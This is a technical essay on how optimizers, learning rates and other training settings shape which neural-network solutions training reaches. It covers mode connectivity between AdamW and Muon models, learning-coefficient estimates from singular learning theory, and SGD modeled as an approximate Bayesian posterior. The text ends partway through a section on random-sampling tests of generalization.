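This is strong evidence that the training setup can change a network's function without changing its accuracy. It's slightly weaker evidence about the optimizer alone, because each combination had its own weight decay, so the runs may have been minimizing different penalized losses. The experiment also matched networks on test error, which doesn't guarantee that they reached equally deep minima. It therefore doesn't establish whether the optimizers led to different minima of the same depth or led some networks to shallower minima when deeper ones existed.

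### Designing an optimizer for its bias

If optimizers reach different solutions, one could choose or design an optimizer for the solutions it reaches. Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers have judged optimizers too much by speed. They also point out that a recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, but that gradients may vanish on the way to some of the weights that would do it.

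One of their examples is an optimizer that produces sparse networks. An existing method called Power-propagation replaces each weight θ with a power of another variable, which makes small weights hard to move. Pascanu and colleagues propose keeping the model's original parameterization and multiplying each weight's gradient by |θ|^β, where β is positive. A weight near zero then barely moves, so training relies on weights that are already large, and one can delete many of the small ones afterward. This slows training and requires careful tuning, but it produces a sparse network even though the loss has no term for sparsity.

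Another experiment tested forgetting by training a network on pairs of digits in sequence, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The final network was accurate only on the last pair when trained with Adam, but kept some accuracy on earlier pairs when trained with Shampoo, which accounts for how weights interact. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't remove the difference.

Pascanu and colleagues consider the objection that rewriting the model, as Power-propagation does, could produce the same effects. They don't dispute this, but reply that changing the optimizer is sometimes easier, especially when fine-tuning a large model whose architecture is already fixed. The objection also matters for the geometric account, because if changing the optimizer is equivalent to changing the model's coordinates, geometry might be able to explain the differences after all.

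### Does each optimizer have its own ranking?

A defender of the geometric account could reply that gradient descent, sign descent and spectral descent each measure step length differently. Each optimizer therefore has its own geometry, or metric, on weight space and may follow a ranking specific to that geometry.

This reply mostly fails for rankings by λ, which measures how volume shrinks. Switching from one fixed norm to another multiplies every volume in weight space by the same constant, so gradient descent, sign descent and spectral descent all give the same ranking by volume. If the metric varies smoothly from point to point, the constant can differ between solutions, but the exponent λ stays the same as long as the metric never becomes zero or infinite.

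The sparse optimizer multiplies the gradient by |θ|, which corresponds to a metric in which a small interval dθ has length dθ/√|θ|. The factor 1/√|θ| becomes infinite at θ = 0, and this can change how minima rank. For example, the one-weight loss L = θ²(θ − 1)² has minima at 0 and 1, and in ordinary volume λ is 1/2 at both. In the optimizer's metric, the region around 0 with loss below ε has a length of about 4ε^(1/4), so λ falls to 1/4 at 0 but stays at 1/2 at 1. The sparse solution, θ = 0, now ranks higher. But with small steps, a run that starts at θ = 0.7 still ends at 1, because rescaling the gradient of a single weight can't reverse its direction. So an optimizer's metric can change the ranking without changing which minimum training reaches.

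The reply is more convincing for measures of flatness that depend on the choice of coordinates. Earlier researchers had derived tr(H) from SGD's update rule. Li and colleagues derived tr(Diag(H)^(1/2)) from Adam's, then used both measures to predict how the two optimizers would differ on the low-rank matrix. Geometry helps predict the outcome in that case, but the explanation still depends on the optimizer, because someone who knew the whole loss landscape but not the optimizer couldn't tell which point on the ellipse training would reach.

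An optimizer-relative account rules out the strong claim that the landscape alone determines the outcome. It is compatible with the weak claim if λ ranks the solutions first and the optimizer's measure decides only among tied solutions, as on the smooth surface in the theorem. The measure also has to come from the update rule, as it does in the theorem, because a defender who assigned each optimizer a ranking after seeing its solutions could accommodate any result.

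The network with seven inputs and seven outputs is a harder test for this combined account. If the solution that memorizes the 14 pairings has a higher λ than the one with the shared structure, the two solutions aren't tied. A measure of flatness suited to spectral descent might still explain why training reached the memorizing solution, but that measure would replace λ as the way to rank solutions.

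## Paths between solutions from different training settings

Suppose two optimizers reach different solutions with the same loss. If every path between the solutions crosses high loss, they lie in separate basins. A geometric ranking could then apply within each basin, but something else would have to explain the choice of basin. If a low-loss path joins the solutions, one ranking could in principle cover both. Researchers therefore look for low-loss paths between trained networks, whose existence is called mode connectivity.

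### How to look for a path

The simplest path between two solutions w_A and w_B is the straight line (1 − t)w_A + tw_B, where t runs from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on a path exceeds the straight-line interpolation of the losses at its ends. If the ends have losses of 0.10 and 0.20 and the excess is largest halfway, where the loss is 0.45, the barrier is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30.

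Two solutions can be connected by a low-loss path even if the loss rises along the straight line between them. The loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is zero at (2, 0.5) and at (0.5, 2), but it is 0.158 halfway between them. A path with a bend at (1, 1) has a barrier of only 0.008, and one that follows the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has none. However, every path between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has a barrier, because w₁ must pass through zero, where the output is 0 and the loss is ½.

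Researchers find the bend in a path between two neural networks by training its position. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, start the bend halfway between the two networks. At each step, they pick a random point on the path, compute the gradient of the loss there and move the bend to lower that loss.

The order of the neurons can also create a barrier. A network with two ReLU neurons can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with incoming weights (1, −1). Swapping the neurons gives weights (−1, 1) and the same function, but halfway between the two, both weights are zero and so is the output. To avoid such barriers, researchers reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before interpolating between the networks.

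In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues independently reported low-loss curves between networks trained from different random starts. Entezari and colleagues hypothesized in 2021 that straight low-loss paths would connect SGD solutions once their neurons were aligned. The early curve-finding methods now look less reliable. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues report in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) that a bug in Garipov's training script had limited the method to nearby solutions. In their four runs of Draxler's method, the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a trained network and 2.3 for an untrained one.

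Tian and colleagues propose a method that changes the network one layer at a time. It moves a layer's weights slightly toward their target, rescales them to keep their original spread, trains for a few steps and repeats. For each of three image classifiers, they connected at least ten pairs of independently trained networks without reordering any neurons. With extra tuning, they kept the training loss below 0.006 along a whole path. They conjecture that all SGD solutions lie in one connected low-loss set, whatever the random seed or settings, but no theory yet supports this for realistic networks.

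### Changing one setting at a time

Gotmare and colleagues tested whether connectivity survives a change of training settings. They trained a VGG16 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with SGD, then trained six variants that each differed from it in one respect:

- Adam instead of SGD, with a suitable learning rate
- batches of 4,000 images instead of 100
- a learning rate that fell steadily instead of in steps
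- weight decay 100 times weaker
- larger initial weights
- no random cropping of the training images

After the bend in each path was trained for a few epochs, every point on all six paths classified new images almost as well as the networks at the path's ends. The paths also connect any two variants through the original network. This is direct evidence that Adam and SGD, or large and small batches, need not end in isolated basins. The evidence comes from one architecture and one dataset, and it mainly compares accuracy, which may barely change even when the loss changes moderately.

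There is little evidence about the effect of the learning rate alone. Gotmare and colleagues changed its schedule but not its starting value. Tian and colleagues connected two networks that differed in both learning rate and weight decay. They also found low-loss paths for networks trained at a constantly large learning rate with no weight decay. In *Unveiling the Dynamics of Information Interplay in Supervised Learning* (2024), a low-loss straight line joined two networks with the same initial weights but different data orders on CIFAR-10 only after the researchers lowered the learning rate to 0.0003. Both networks in each pair had the same learning rate, so the result concerns how far apart similar runs drift, not whether runs at different rates are connected.

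*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) isolates the learning rate better with a fine-tuning experiment. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with a small added box whose position often gave away the class, then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. After fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate, a straight low-loss path still connected the network to the original, and the network still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, the network learned to ignore the box, and a loss barrier appeared on the straight path, even after alignment. The learning rate therefore affected both the function and the straight-line barrier, but the researchers compared each fine-tuned network with its starting point, not with one fine-tuned at another rate, and did not search for curved paths in this test.

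A more direct test would be to train networks on the same data at several learning rates, so that some reach the edge of stability and others do not, and then search for paths between networks with equal loss.

### AdamW and Muon in theory

In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask how connectivity changes when only the solutions that a particular optimizer could settle at are considered. They start with weight decay, which at strength c and learning rate η shrinks the weights by a fraction ηc at each step. Muon's own update has a spectral norm of at most η, so the shrinking outweighs the update when the spectral norm of the weights is above 1/c. In the long run, Muon therefore confines each weight matrix to a norm ball, the set of matrices with spectral norm at most 1/c. For AdamW, the corresponding limit applies to the largest absolute value of any weight.

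These balls can differ greatly. A 100 × 100 matrix of ones has a largest entry of 1 but a spectral norm of 100. AdamW could settle at this matrix with c = 1, but Muon would need c to be 0.01 or less. The spectral norm is never smaller than the largest entry, so at equal c Muon's ball lies inside AdamW's. If both balls contain solutions, they must therefore share some unless AdamW's weight decay is stronger than Muon's.

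Zhang and colleagues prove that in a wide enough two-layer ReLU network, the zero-loss solutions inside each ball form a connected set. They first show that one can continuously reduce any solution to a limited number of active neurons, by combining neurons that respond to the same training examples. That leaves enough unused neurons to hold a second solution. If f_A and f_B are the functions of the two solutions, multiplying all of A's weights by √(1 − t) and all of B's by √t gives a network that computes

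(1 − t)f_A + tf_B.

Both functions fit the training data, so every mixture does too, and the weights stay inside the ball throughout.

The width that the proof requires can be enormous. For Muon, it is 4P neurons, where P is the number of subsets of the training examples that a single neuron can respond to. That is about 800 neurons for 100 examples in general position with two inputs each, and about 2 × 10²² for 1,000 examples with ten inputs each. This width is sufficient but not necessary, so solutions in much narrower networks may also be connected.

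At large width, AdamW's and Muon's solution sets may overlap or be separate, depending on the data and the weight decay. Increasing one optimizer's weight decay shrinks its ball and can separate the sets. Even when they are separate, both lie in a single connected zero-loss set, so a zero-loss path still joins them, but it has to pass through weights where neither optimizer could settle.

### A barrier between AdamW and Muon

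In a very narrow network, the zero-loss set can split into disconnected pieces. Zhang and colleagues construct an example with two hidden neurons, training inputs in opposite pairs x and −x, and a target of 1 for every input. A ReLU neuron without a bias can't respond to both x and −x, so each neuron must respond to one input from each pair. With d pairs, there are 2^d ways to do this, or half as many if we ignore the order of the neurons.

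Changing from one division to another requires crossing a loss barrier. For a neuron to switch from x to −x, it must at some point respond to neither. The other neuron then responds to just one of the two inputs, so the output for the remaining input is 0 instead of 1. The squared-error loss is therefore at least ½, as on the way from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) in the two-weight example.

The formulas show how AdamW and Muon lead to different divisions. In one instance with 16 pairs, one division makes the network compute |v·x| with v = (1, 1, …, 1), and another gives v = (2, 0, …, 0). AdamW's limit favors the first vector because its largest entry is smaller, while Muon's favors the second because its length is 2 instead of 4. With suitable weight decay, an AdamW run that reaches zero loss must therefore learn to add up all 16 coordinates of x, while a Muon run must learn to use only the first.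 The two networks agree on all 32 training inputs but differ on most others.

This example refutes the strong geometric claim, but it doesn't show an optimizer overriding a preference in the loss landscape. Near every solution, the 32 outputs respond independently to changes in the 34 weights, so λ is 16 at every solution. AdamW and Muon lead to different solutions, but those solutions have the same λ.

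The separation also requires c to be in a narrow range. In the instance with 16 pairs, that range is about 0.97 to 1 for AdamW and about 0.43 to 0.5 for Muon. With weaker weight decay, the balls contain solutions of several kinds, and the theorem no longer determines which kind training will find. For comparison, the tuned weight decay in the same paper's language models was 0.1 or 0.01.

The theory describes all zero-loss solutions inside a ball, but training may reach only some of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a family of optimizers that includes an idealized Muon, every such solution can be the end point of a run. In their proof, however, the run starts at the solution and stays there, so the result doesn't cover runs from ordinary initial weights.

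### AdamW and Muon in language models

Zhang and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style language models on five text datasets, tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer. Most of the experiments used models with about 30 million parameters. To connect two models, they converted both to a standard form, then learned how to reorder the second model's neurons and attention heads and rotate its internal signals. These changes don't alter the model's function. They then added a trainable bend to the path between the two models.

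For pairs of AdamW models trained on BookCorpus, the bend reduced the average barrier in validation loss from 0.34 to 0.05. Across all five datasets, it reduced the barriers from 0.26–0.45 to 0.04–0.06 for AdamW and from 0.18–0.43 to 0.01–0.06 for Muon.

The models on the path from AdamW to Muon were larger. The paper gives their size as about 50 million parameters, but the dimensions it lists imply at least 150 million. Along the path, the researchers tracked the stable rank of a weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Four equal singular values give a stable rank of 4, while values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.03. Muon's equal-sized steps tend to make the singular values more even, which raises the stable rank.

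| Position on the path | Stable rank | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (AdamW) | 60.6 | 3.51 |
| 0.1 | 61.1 | 3.53 |
| 0.3 | 77.8 | 3.55 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 | 3.53 |
| 0.7 | 108.1 | 3.55 |
| 0.9 | 123.3 | 3.52 |
| 1 (Muon) | 139.9 | 3.48 |

Along the path between the AdamW and Muon models, the stable rank more than doubles, while the loss stays between 3.48 and 3.55. On paths between two models trained with the same optimizer, the stable rank hardly changes. The barrier at the listed points is about 0.06, similar to the barriers between models trained with the same optimizer. So at this scale, there is no sign that AdamW and Muon end in separate basins, even though their weights differ clearly in structure.

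A barrier of 0.06 is small in terms of perplexity but large in the free-energy formula, F ≈ nL + λ log n. It raises the model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between, by about 6%. But the models trained on about 983 million tokens. If each token counts as an example, an extra loss of 0.06 adds about 59 million to F, and λ would have to be nearly 3 million lower to compensate. The two ends of the path differ in loss by 0.03, which is also too much for a comparison at equal loss, so this experiment can't reveal an override.

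### Connected does not mean reachable

A path found by optimization proves that a low-loss route exists, but not that training would follow it. The bend in the path is a full set of weights that researchers train on the data, so the middle of the path is partly a newly trained network. Failing to find a path is even weaker evidence, since a better search might succeed. For example, the higher barriers that Yu and Morozov found between L-BFGS solutions are only upper limits on the lowest barrier between those solutions.

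Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, suggest why SGD might not move along such paths. In their toy model, the loss is ½g(y)x², a valley with a level floor along y and curvature g(y) across it. Noise keeps x away from zero, which pushes the weights toward flatter parts of the valley, as the oscillation does at the edge of stability.

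To look for this effect in real networks, they trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and connected them using Draxler's method. The loss was often lower along the paths than at their ends, but the curvature was much higher. They then started SGD at points on a path and projected each step back onto it. The weights drifted to the nearer end, even where the loss rose in that direction. They drifted faster with smaller batches and, at equal training time, with larger learning rates.

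The experiment shows that noise can keep SGD near one end of a path that has no loss barrier. It doesn't show where SGD would go unconstrained, because without the projection SGD left the path in other directions. The high curvature may also come partly from the search for the path, and a flatter path might exist. The search used the highest learning rate for only 10 epochs, whereas the networks at the ends had trained at that rate for 60.

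Noise in the toy model makes the weights spend more time in the parts of the valley with more volume, as a geometry-first account would predict. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the weights spend half as much time where the curvature is four times as high. But λ is 1/2 all along the valley, so differences in λ can't explain this effect. The strength of the effect also depends on the learning rate and batch size.

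### What one connected set implies for the ranking

Solutions in a connected set can compute very different functions. Lubana and colleagues trained one network on images with the box and another on images without it. Moving the box to a random position greatly reduced the first network's accuracy but had no effect on the second's. A simple curve still connected the two networks with no loss of accuracy on images with the box, but a straight line did not, even after alignment. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also stresses that networks along connecting curves make different predictions on test data, so the curves aren't merely a product of symmetry.

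Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no low-loss straight line joins two aligned networks, they must rely on different features of the data. But networks that rely on different features can still be joined by such a line. For example, if two inputs are always equal in the training data, a linear model can rely on either one, and every weighted average of the two solutions fits equally well. *Flat oceans* (2026) therefore measures changes in loss and changes in function separately.

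The width theorem makes connectedness even weaker evidence. Its proof joins any two solutions inside a ball by fading one out while fading the other in, regardless of what they compute, so in a wide enough network a solution that memorizes the training data would be connected to one that generalizes.

The learning coefficient λ can also vary within a connected set, as it does on the two crossing lines where w₁²w₂⁴ is zero. The drift toward lower λ that Larsson describes requires a connected set, but connectedness doesn't cause gradient descent to drift that way.

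Connectedness supports the weak geometric claim's picture of training as selection within one large region, where a single ranking could apply. But it also makes the claim harder to defend against exceptions. If a defender specifies the region beforehand as everything that training can reach without crossing a loss barrier, and nearly all solutions are connected, then the region includes nearly all of them. Any run that ends at a lower-ranked solution of equal loss is then an override. None of these path experiments measured λ, so they don't show whether AdamW, Muon or SGD produces such runs.

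## What the learning coefficient records when training settings change

Few of the experiments on learning rates, optimizers and paths measured λ, the exponent by which the geometric account ranks solutions. Lau and colleagues, however, trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, changing one SGD setting at a time and estimating λ at regular intervals.

### The ResNet18 experiment

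| Setting varied | Values | Held fixed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024, doubling each time | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

The experiments used five random seeds for each configuration. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower estimated learning coefficient λ and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss fell close to zero in most runs. The effects of learning rate and batch size also held with momentum of 0.9. A stronger L2 penalty on the weights lowered the estimates too.

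Taken at face value, this result means that small learning rates overrode the geometric ranking, which favors solutions with a lower λ. Those runs ended at solutions with a higher λ, although the same landscape contains solutions with a lower λ and nearly the same loss. Large learning rates moved training toward the lower-λ solutions. The sharpness threshold 2/η is 400 at the lowest learning rate and 10 at the highest, so the larger rates may have ruled out sharp solutions that also had a high λ.

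Two features of the design leave room for other explanations. The runs had equal numbers of steps, so the run with learning rate 0.2 had 40 times as much training time (learning rate times steps) as the run with 0.005. If SGD drifts slowly toward lower λ, as Larsson's analysis suggests it might, the runs with smaller learning rates may have stopped before the drift was complete. The losses were also only roughly equal. The free energy multiplies the loss by the number of examples, here 50,000, so a difference of 0.001 in loss changes it as much as a difference of 4.6 in λ.

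### How the estimator works

No one knows the true λ of a trained ResNet18, so Lau and colleagues estimated it by sampling. The sampler starts at the trained weights w*. At each step it follows the gradient from one batch, adds random noise, and pulls the weights gently back toward w*. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The estimate is

λ̂ = t × (average loss during sampling − loss at w*), with t = n / log n.

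The formula follows from the definition of λ as a volume exponent. If the volume with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, and the sampler visits a point of excess loss ε with probability proportional to e^(−tε), then the excess loss has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1)e^(−tε). Its mean is λ/t, so multiplying the mean by t gives λ. For CIFAR-10, t is about 4,620, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss gives an estimate of about 46.

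The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together with no nonlinearity between them. Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for these networks, and Lau and colleagues' estimates matched the theoretical values in networks with up to 100 million weights. However, each theoretical value is the lowest λ of any of the network's minima, which may differ from λ at the minimum they sampled.

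In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) constructed minima whose learning coefficient, λ, is known and compared estimates against it. SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate minima. At step sizes where it was accurate on average, a significant fraction of its estimates diverged. Samplers that rescale their steps the way RMSProp or Adam does were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. In a small language model, SGLD with too large a step could return plausible but wrong values with no obvious warning.

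### What else could lower the estimate

For ResNet18, Lau and colleagues interpret only the differences between networks. They tuned the sampler once for each set of experiments and used the same settings for every network in the set. But sharing settings can produce lower estimates for flatter networks even when λ is the same.

Each direction in which the loss is ½ax² adds ½ to the learning coefficient λ, whatever its curvature a. The ResNet18 experiment on learning rates ran the sampler for 3,000 steps with a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and averaged the loss over the last 300 steps. Ignoring batch noise, one can calculate how much each direction would add to the estimate of λ.

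| Curvature a | Contribution to λ | Expected contribution to λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The sampler starts at the bottom of the valley, and 3,000 steps aren't enough for it to spread out in shallow directions. Those directions therefore contribute little to the estimated learning coefficient.

Under SGD, higher learning rates and smaller batches lead to lower sharpness. Curvature under cross-entropy also falls as a network becomes more confident, and the runs with high learning rates had more training time to become confident. Some of the drop in the estimated learning coefficient, λ̂, may therefore reflect lower curvature.

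Researchers could check this by recalibrating the sampler for each network. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes the usual procedure of trying many step sizes and looking for a range where the estimate stays constant. Lau and colleagues also advise running the sampler until its loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow rise can mean the estimate is significantly too low.

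The formula for λ̂ also assumes that w* is a local minimum, but cross-entropy may not have one when a network fits every training label. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that on a linear loss the usual estimate is negative, because the sampler reaches points with lower loss than its starting point. An alternative estimate, t² times the variance of the loss, is positive. The size of both estimates depends on how tightly the sampler is held near w*.

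Batch noise also biases the variance estimate. In five networks trained on MNIST, Cai found that the estimate fell between epochs 40 and 100. After a correction for noise in the loss measurements, it instead reached a low point in mid-training and then rose. The averages that Lau and colleagues used don't have this bias, but the example shows how much a trend in λ̂ can depend on the method.

Lau and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with SGD and with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to minimize the free energy around the current weights, using 80 runs of each. The estimated learning coefficients were around 1,000 in a network with 1.9 million weights, and they were lower for entropy-SGD. If the estimates are right, ordinary SGD misses solutions that rank higher by free energy.

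Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, varied the settings of SGD and Adam on MNIST and found relatively little correlation between SGD's learning rate and λ̂. They found a correlation with batch size but attributed it to the estimator. Averaged over all settings, Adam had a lower λ̂ than SGD (3.1 against 12.5) but also lower test accuracy (90.4% against 94.1%), the opposite of the pattern in ResNet18. These estimates varied widely and came from chains of only 400 steps with no warm-up period, so they are weak evidence against the ResNet18 result, but they show that the pattern isn't yet reliable across experiments.

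### Sharpness and λ are different quantities

Even a perfect estimator of λ would miss some of what a large learning rate does. On the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the minima along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 all have λ = 1/2 but differ in sharpness, S = w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below ε form a strip around this curve, whose width is about

2√(2ε/S).

Sharpness therefore changes the width by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent of ε.

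Gradient descent from (10, 0.11) with a learning rate of 0.025 catapults along this curve. The sharpness starts at about 100, above the threshold of 80. After about 20 steps, the run settles near (7.16, 0.14), where the sharpness is 51. The catapult therefore selects among solutions that have the same λ.

The free energy does distinguish these solutions slightly. If the Hessian H at a minimum has no zero eigenvalues and the model has d weights, then

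F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H.

Curvature appears only in the last term, which doesn't grow with n. On the curve w₁w₂ = 1, the strip is about seven times wider at (1, 1) than at (10, 0.1), which lowers the free energy by about 2 for any n. Reducing λ by ½ would lower it by 5.4 at n = 50,000, and by more as n grows.

With many weights, the constant can be large. Halving the curvature in 1,000 directions lowers F by 347, which at n = 50,000 is the same reduction as lowering λ by 32. The flatness produced by a large learning rate could therefore affect which solution a Bayesian learner favors at realistic amounts of data, even when the solutions have different λ. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the local volume directly, so it doesn't need to separate the exponent from the constant.

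λ's advantage over sharpness and volume is that it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. If we replace w₁ with 10a and w₂ with b/10, the loss becomes ½(ab − 1)² and the point (10, 0.1) becomes (1, 1). The sharpness there falls from about 100 to 2, but λ is still ½. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Such a change, like a smooth change of metric, alters only the constant factor in the volume.

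The estimator doesn't automatically have this property. Lau and colleagues rescaled two layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude and the estimates stayed the same, but they had to adjust the sampler's steps by hand to match the rescaling. In ordinary use the correct adjustment is unknown, and the sampler they describe for ResNet18 makes no such adjustment.

### When SGD might resemble a posterior

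The ResNet18 experiment does not explain why SGD would follow a ranking by λ. *Almost Bayesian* offers an explanation by modeling the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, with the low-loss regions as the pores. The slope of the loss pushes the weights downhill while gradient noise spreads them out.

Let p(w) be the probability of finding SGD at w, D the strength of the noise and γ a constant that sets the strength of the downhill push. In a steady state the two flows cancel, so

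D∇p = −γp∇L, which gives p ∝ e^(−γL/D)

wherever D is constant. The likelihood of m training examples is e^(−mL), which also decays exponentially with the loss. With γ = 1, raising p to the power mD therefore gives the likelihood, and multiplying by a prior gives the Bayesian posterior. In this sense, SGD's local steady state is a tempered posterior.

The correction for accessibility enters through D. Hennick and De Baerdemacker approximate it as

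D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d),

where ξ is the length scale over which they average and d, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly SGD spreads into new regions. SGD may concentrate in some regions more than the posterior does because it can't easily reach the others.

To test this, they trained a small network from 500 random starts on 512 points in two interlocking crescents. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared SGD's distribution over clusters with an approximate posterior from SGLD. SGD and the posterior favored different clusters, but after the correction the two distributions almost agreed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.009.

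The agreement is less impressive than this number makes it look. The researchers chose ξ partly by checking how well the predicted distribution fitted SGD's actual one, and they started the posterior sampler from SGD solutions with low loss and low λ. The choice of ξ also has a large effect, since a higher λ increases D at ξ = 0.5, the value they used, but decreases D at any ξ above 1.

Another test provides little evidence about λ. The theory predicts that d never exceeds λ, but Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d by multiplying 2λ by the slope of log displacement against log time, so λ cancels out. The test therefore checks only whether the slope is at most ½, meaning that the weights' displacement grows no faster than in an ordinary random walk. Most of the networks they trained to convergence with SGD passed.

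### The assumptions at the edge of stability and under Adam

The derivation depends on several assumptions, some of which conflict with the behavior described in earlier sections.

| Assumption | At the edge of stability | Under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate, treated as continuous time | fails, because the threshold comes from finite steps | fails once preconditioned sharpness reaches its limit |
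| Large batches, with gradient noise driving the diffusion | large batches are possible, but oscillation then replaces noise | the same |
| Noise equally strong in all directions | fails, because oscillation follows the steepest directions | Adam rescales the noise separately for each weight |
| A local steady state | uncertain, because the run can keep moving while it oscillates | must also include Adam's running averages |
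| λ roughly constant within the region | unknown | unknown |

The theory may still describe runs whose learning rate is too low for sharpness to reach the threshold. Many of the MNIST runs used a rate of 0.001, for which the threshold is 2,000. The theory is less likely to describe the ResNet18 runs at the higher learning rates.

Assuming that noise is uniform across directions is a problem even away from the edge of stability. Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from noise proportional to the Hessian, which is stronger in directions of high curvature, and prove that its difference from uniform noise vanishes as the learning rate falls or the batch grows. But all the noise vanishes in that limit, and its relative strength in different directions doesn't change. For a loss of ½ax² with noise proportional to a, the steady state has the same width whatever the curvature, while a posterior is narrower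 where the curvature is higher.

In some landscapes, noise of this shape stops SGD from following the ranking. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* simulates SGD on toy landscapes with one or two weights. In one, the loss curved upward on either side of a line of minima that led to a more degenerate, higher-ranked point. Noise kept pushing SGD off the line, and the slope there carried it toward that point, in broad agreement with the posterior. In another, the second derivative was zero in every direction along the line. The noise vanished there too, so SGD stayed at lower-ranked minima even though no barrier blocked its path. Training for longer seems unlikely to change this.

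The same simulations suggest how a large learning rate could help SGD follow the ranking. On a landscape with one sharp minimum and one degenerate minimum, runs escaped the sharp one only if the learning rate was high enough. Learning rate and sharpness affected the escape rate more than batch size did.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker say their theory is incomplete for Adam. When they continued training the small language model TinyStories-1M, the slope of log displacement was 0.33 with SGD but 0.57 with Adam, above the predicted limit of ½. In their MNIST experiments, λ̂ correlated strongly with how far the weights moved under SGD but not under Adam. They suggest that Adam's rescaling changes the geometry that matters. But rescaling by bounded positive factors leaves λ unchanged, so their explanation can hold only if the rescaling becomes extreme near the solution or the effect doesn't act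 through λ.

### The finite-data objection

Even if SGD did behave like a Bayesian learner, λ might be the wrong quantity for ranking its solutions, because it describes the limit of infinite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* says that this limit may be irrelevant to networks with many weights, and that tiny imperfections in the landscape can change λ completely.

In the loss w⁴ + 0.001w², the quadratic term is a small imperfection, but it dominates near zero and raises λ from ¼, the value for w⁴ alone, to ½. With 50,000 examples, a perfect sampler would still give λ̂ ≈ 0.26. It would take about two billion examples to bring the estimate up to 0.49. At realistic amounts of data, the true λ is therefore a poor guide to the volume that matters for learning.

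The essay gives two more realistic cases. In one, a network learns addition that wraps around, as on a clock face. A theory that treats the network's neurons as independent draws from a fixed distribution predicts the free energy well, and the leading term doesn't come from a basin around any degenerate point. In the other, a product of two smaller matrices approximates a trained network's weight matrix. Singular learning theory's distinctive prediction applies when some singular values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real weight matrices, the singular values tend to decline gradually, and the essay argues that the prediction then fails even as a rough approximation.

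The estimator's success in deep linear networks only partly answers the objection. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that samplers can recover λ in models with about 100 million weights, so high dimension alone doesn't make the theory useless. But the target in these tests is a matrix that the network can represent exactly and whose rank the researchers set, so the tests leave out the small imperfections the objection is about.

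A better reply is that λ̂ can be useful without equaling λ. In the example above, 0.26 correctly describes how the volume changes at the loss tolerance that 50,000 examples can resolve. The essay accepts this point and praises several experiments that use λ̂. But it argues that researchers should interpret λ̂ as a heat capacity, which measures how a system's energy responds to temperature, rather than as a property of an exact singularity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that changes in λ̂ have coincided with known stages of learning in Transformers, but that researchers have matched them only after training and have not yet predicted a transition.

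Defenders of the weak geometric claim could therefore rank solutions by volume at a finite tolerance. That ranking would be more relevant to real training, but unlike λ, it would depend on the coordinates, as sharpness does. They would have to fix the tolerance and the coordinates before comparing optimizers, since either could change which solution ranks higher.

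## Networks found without gradient descent

Researchers can test a ranking by volume without an optimizer by drawing weights at random, keeping the settings that fit the training data, and measuring how well those networks classify new examples. These networks were not trained, so they reflect only the landscape and the distribution of the random weights. If trained networks do no better on new data, training adds little to generalization, but if they do better, training must lead to parts of the low-loss set that random draws rarely reach. Researchers usually compare only accuracy, so a match would not show whether the two methods find the same functions.

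The volume hypothesis holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that don't. It predicts that networks found by random sampling will perform about as well as those found by gradient descent. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* gave early support for a related idea. It trained one image classifier with 11 gradient methods and two methods that don't use gradients, and all 13 versions generalized far better than a linear model. But a method can search the landscape selectively without using gradients, so random sampling is a cleaner test.

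### Guess and check

The simplest sampler, guess and check, draws a complete set of weights and discards it if the network gets any training example wrong. With two classes, a random labeling matches n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it would take about 65,000 guesses to fit 16 examples and 4 billion to fit 32.

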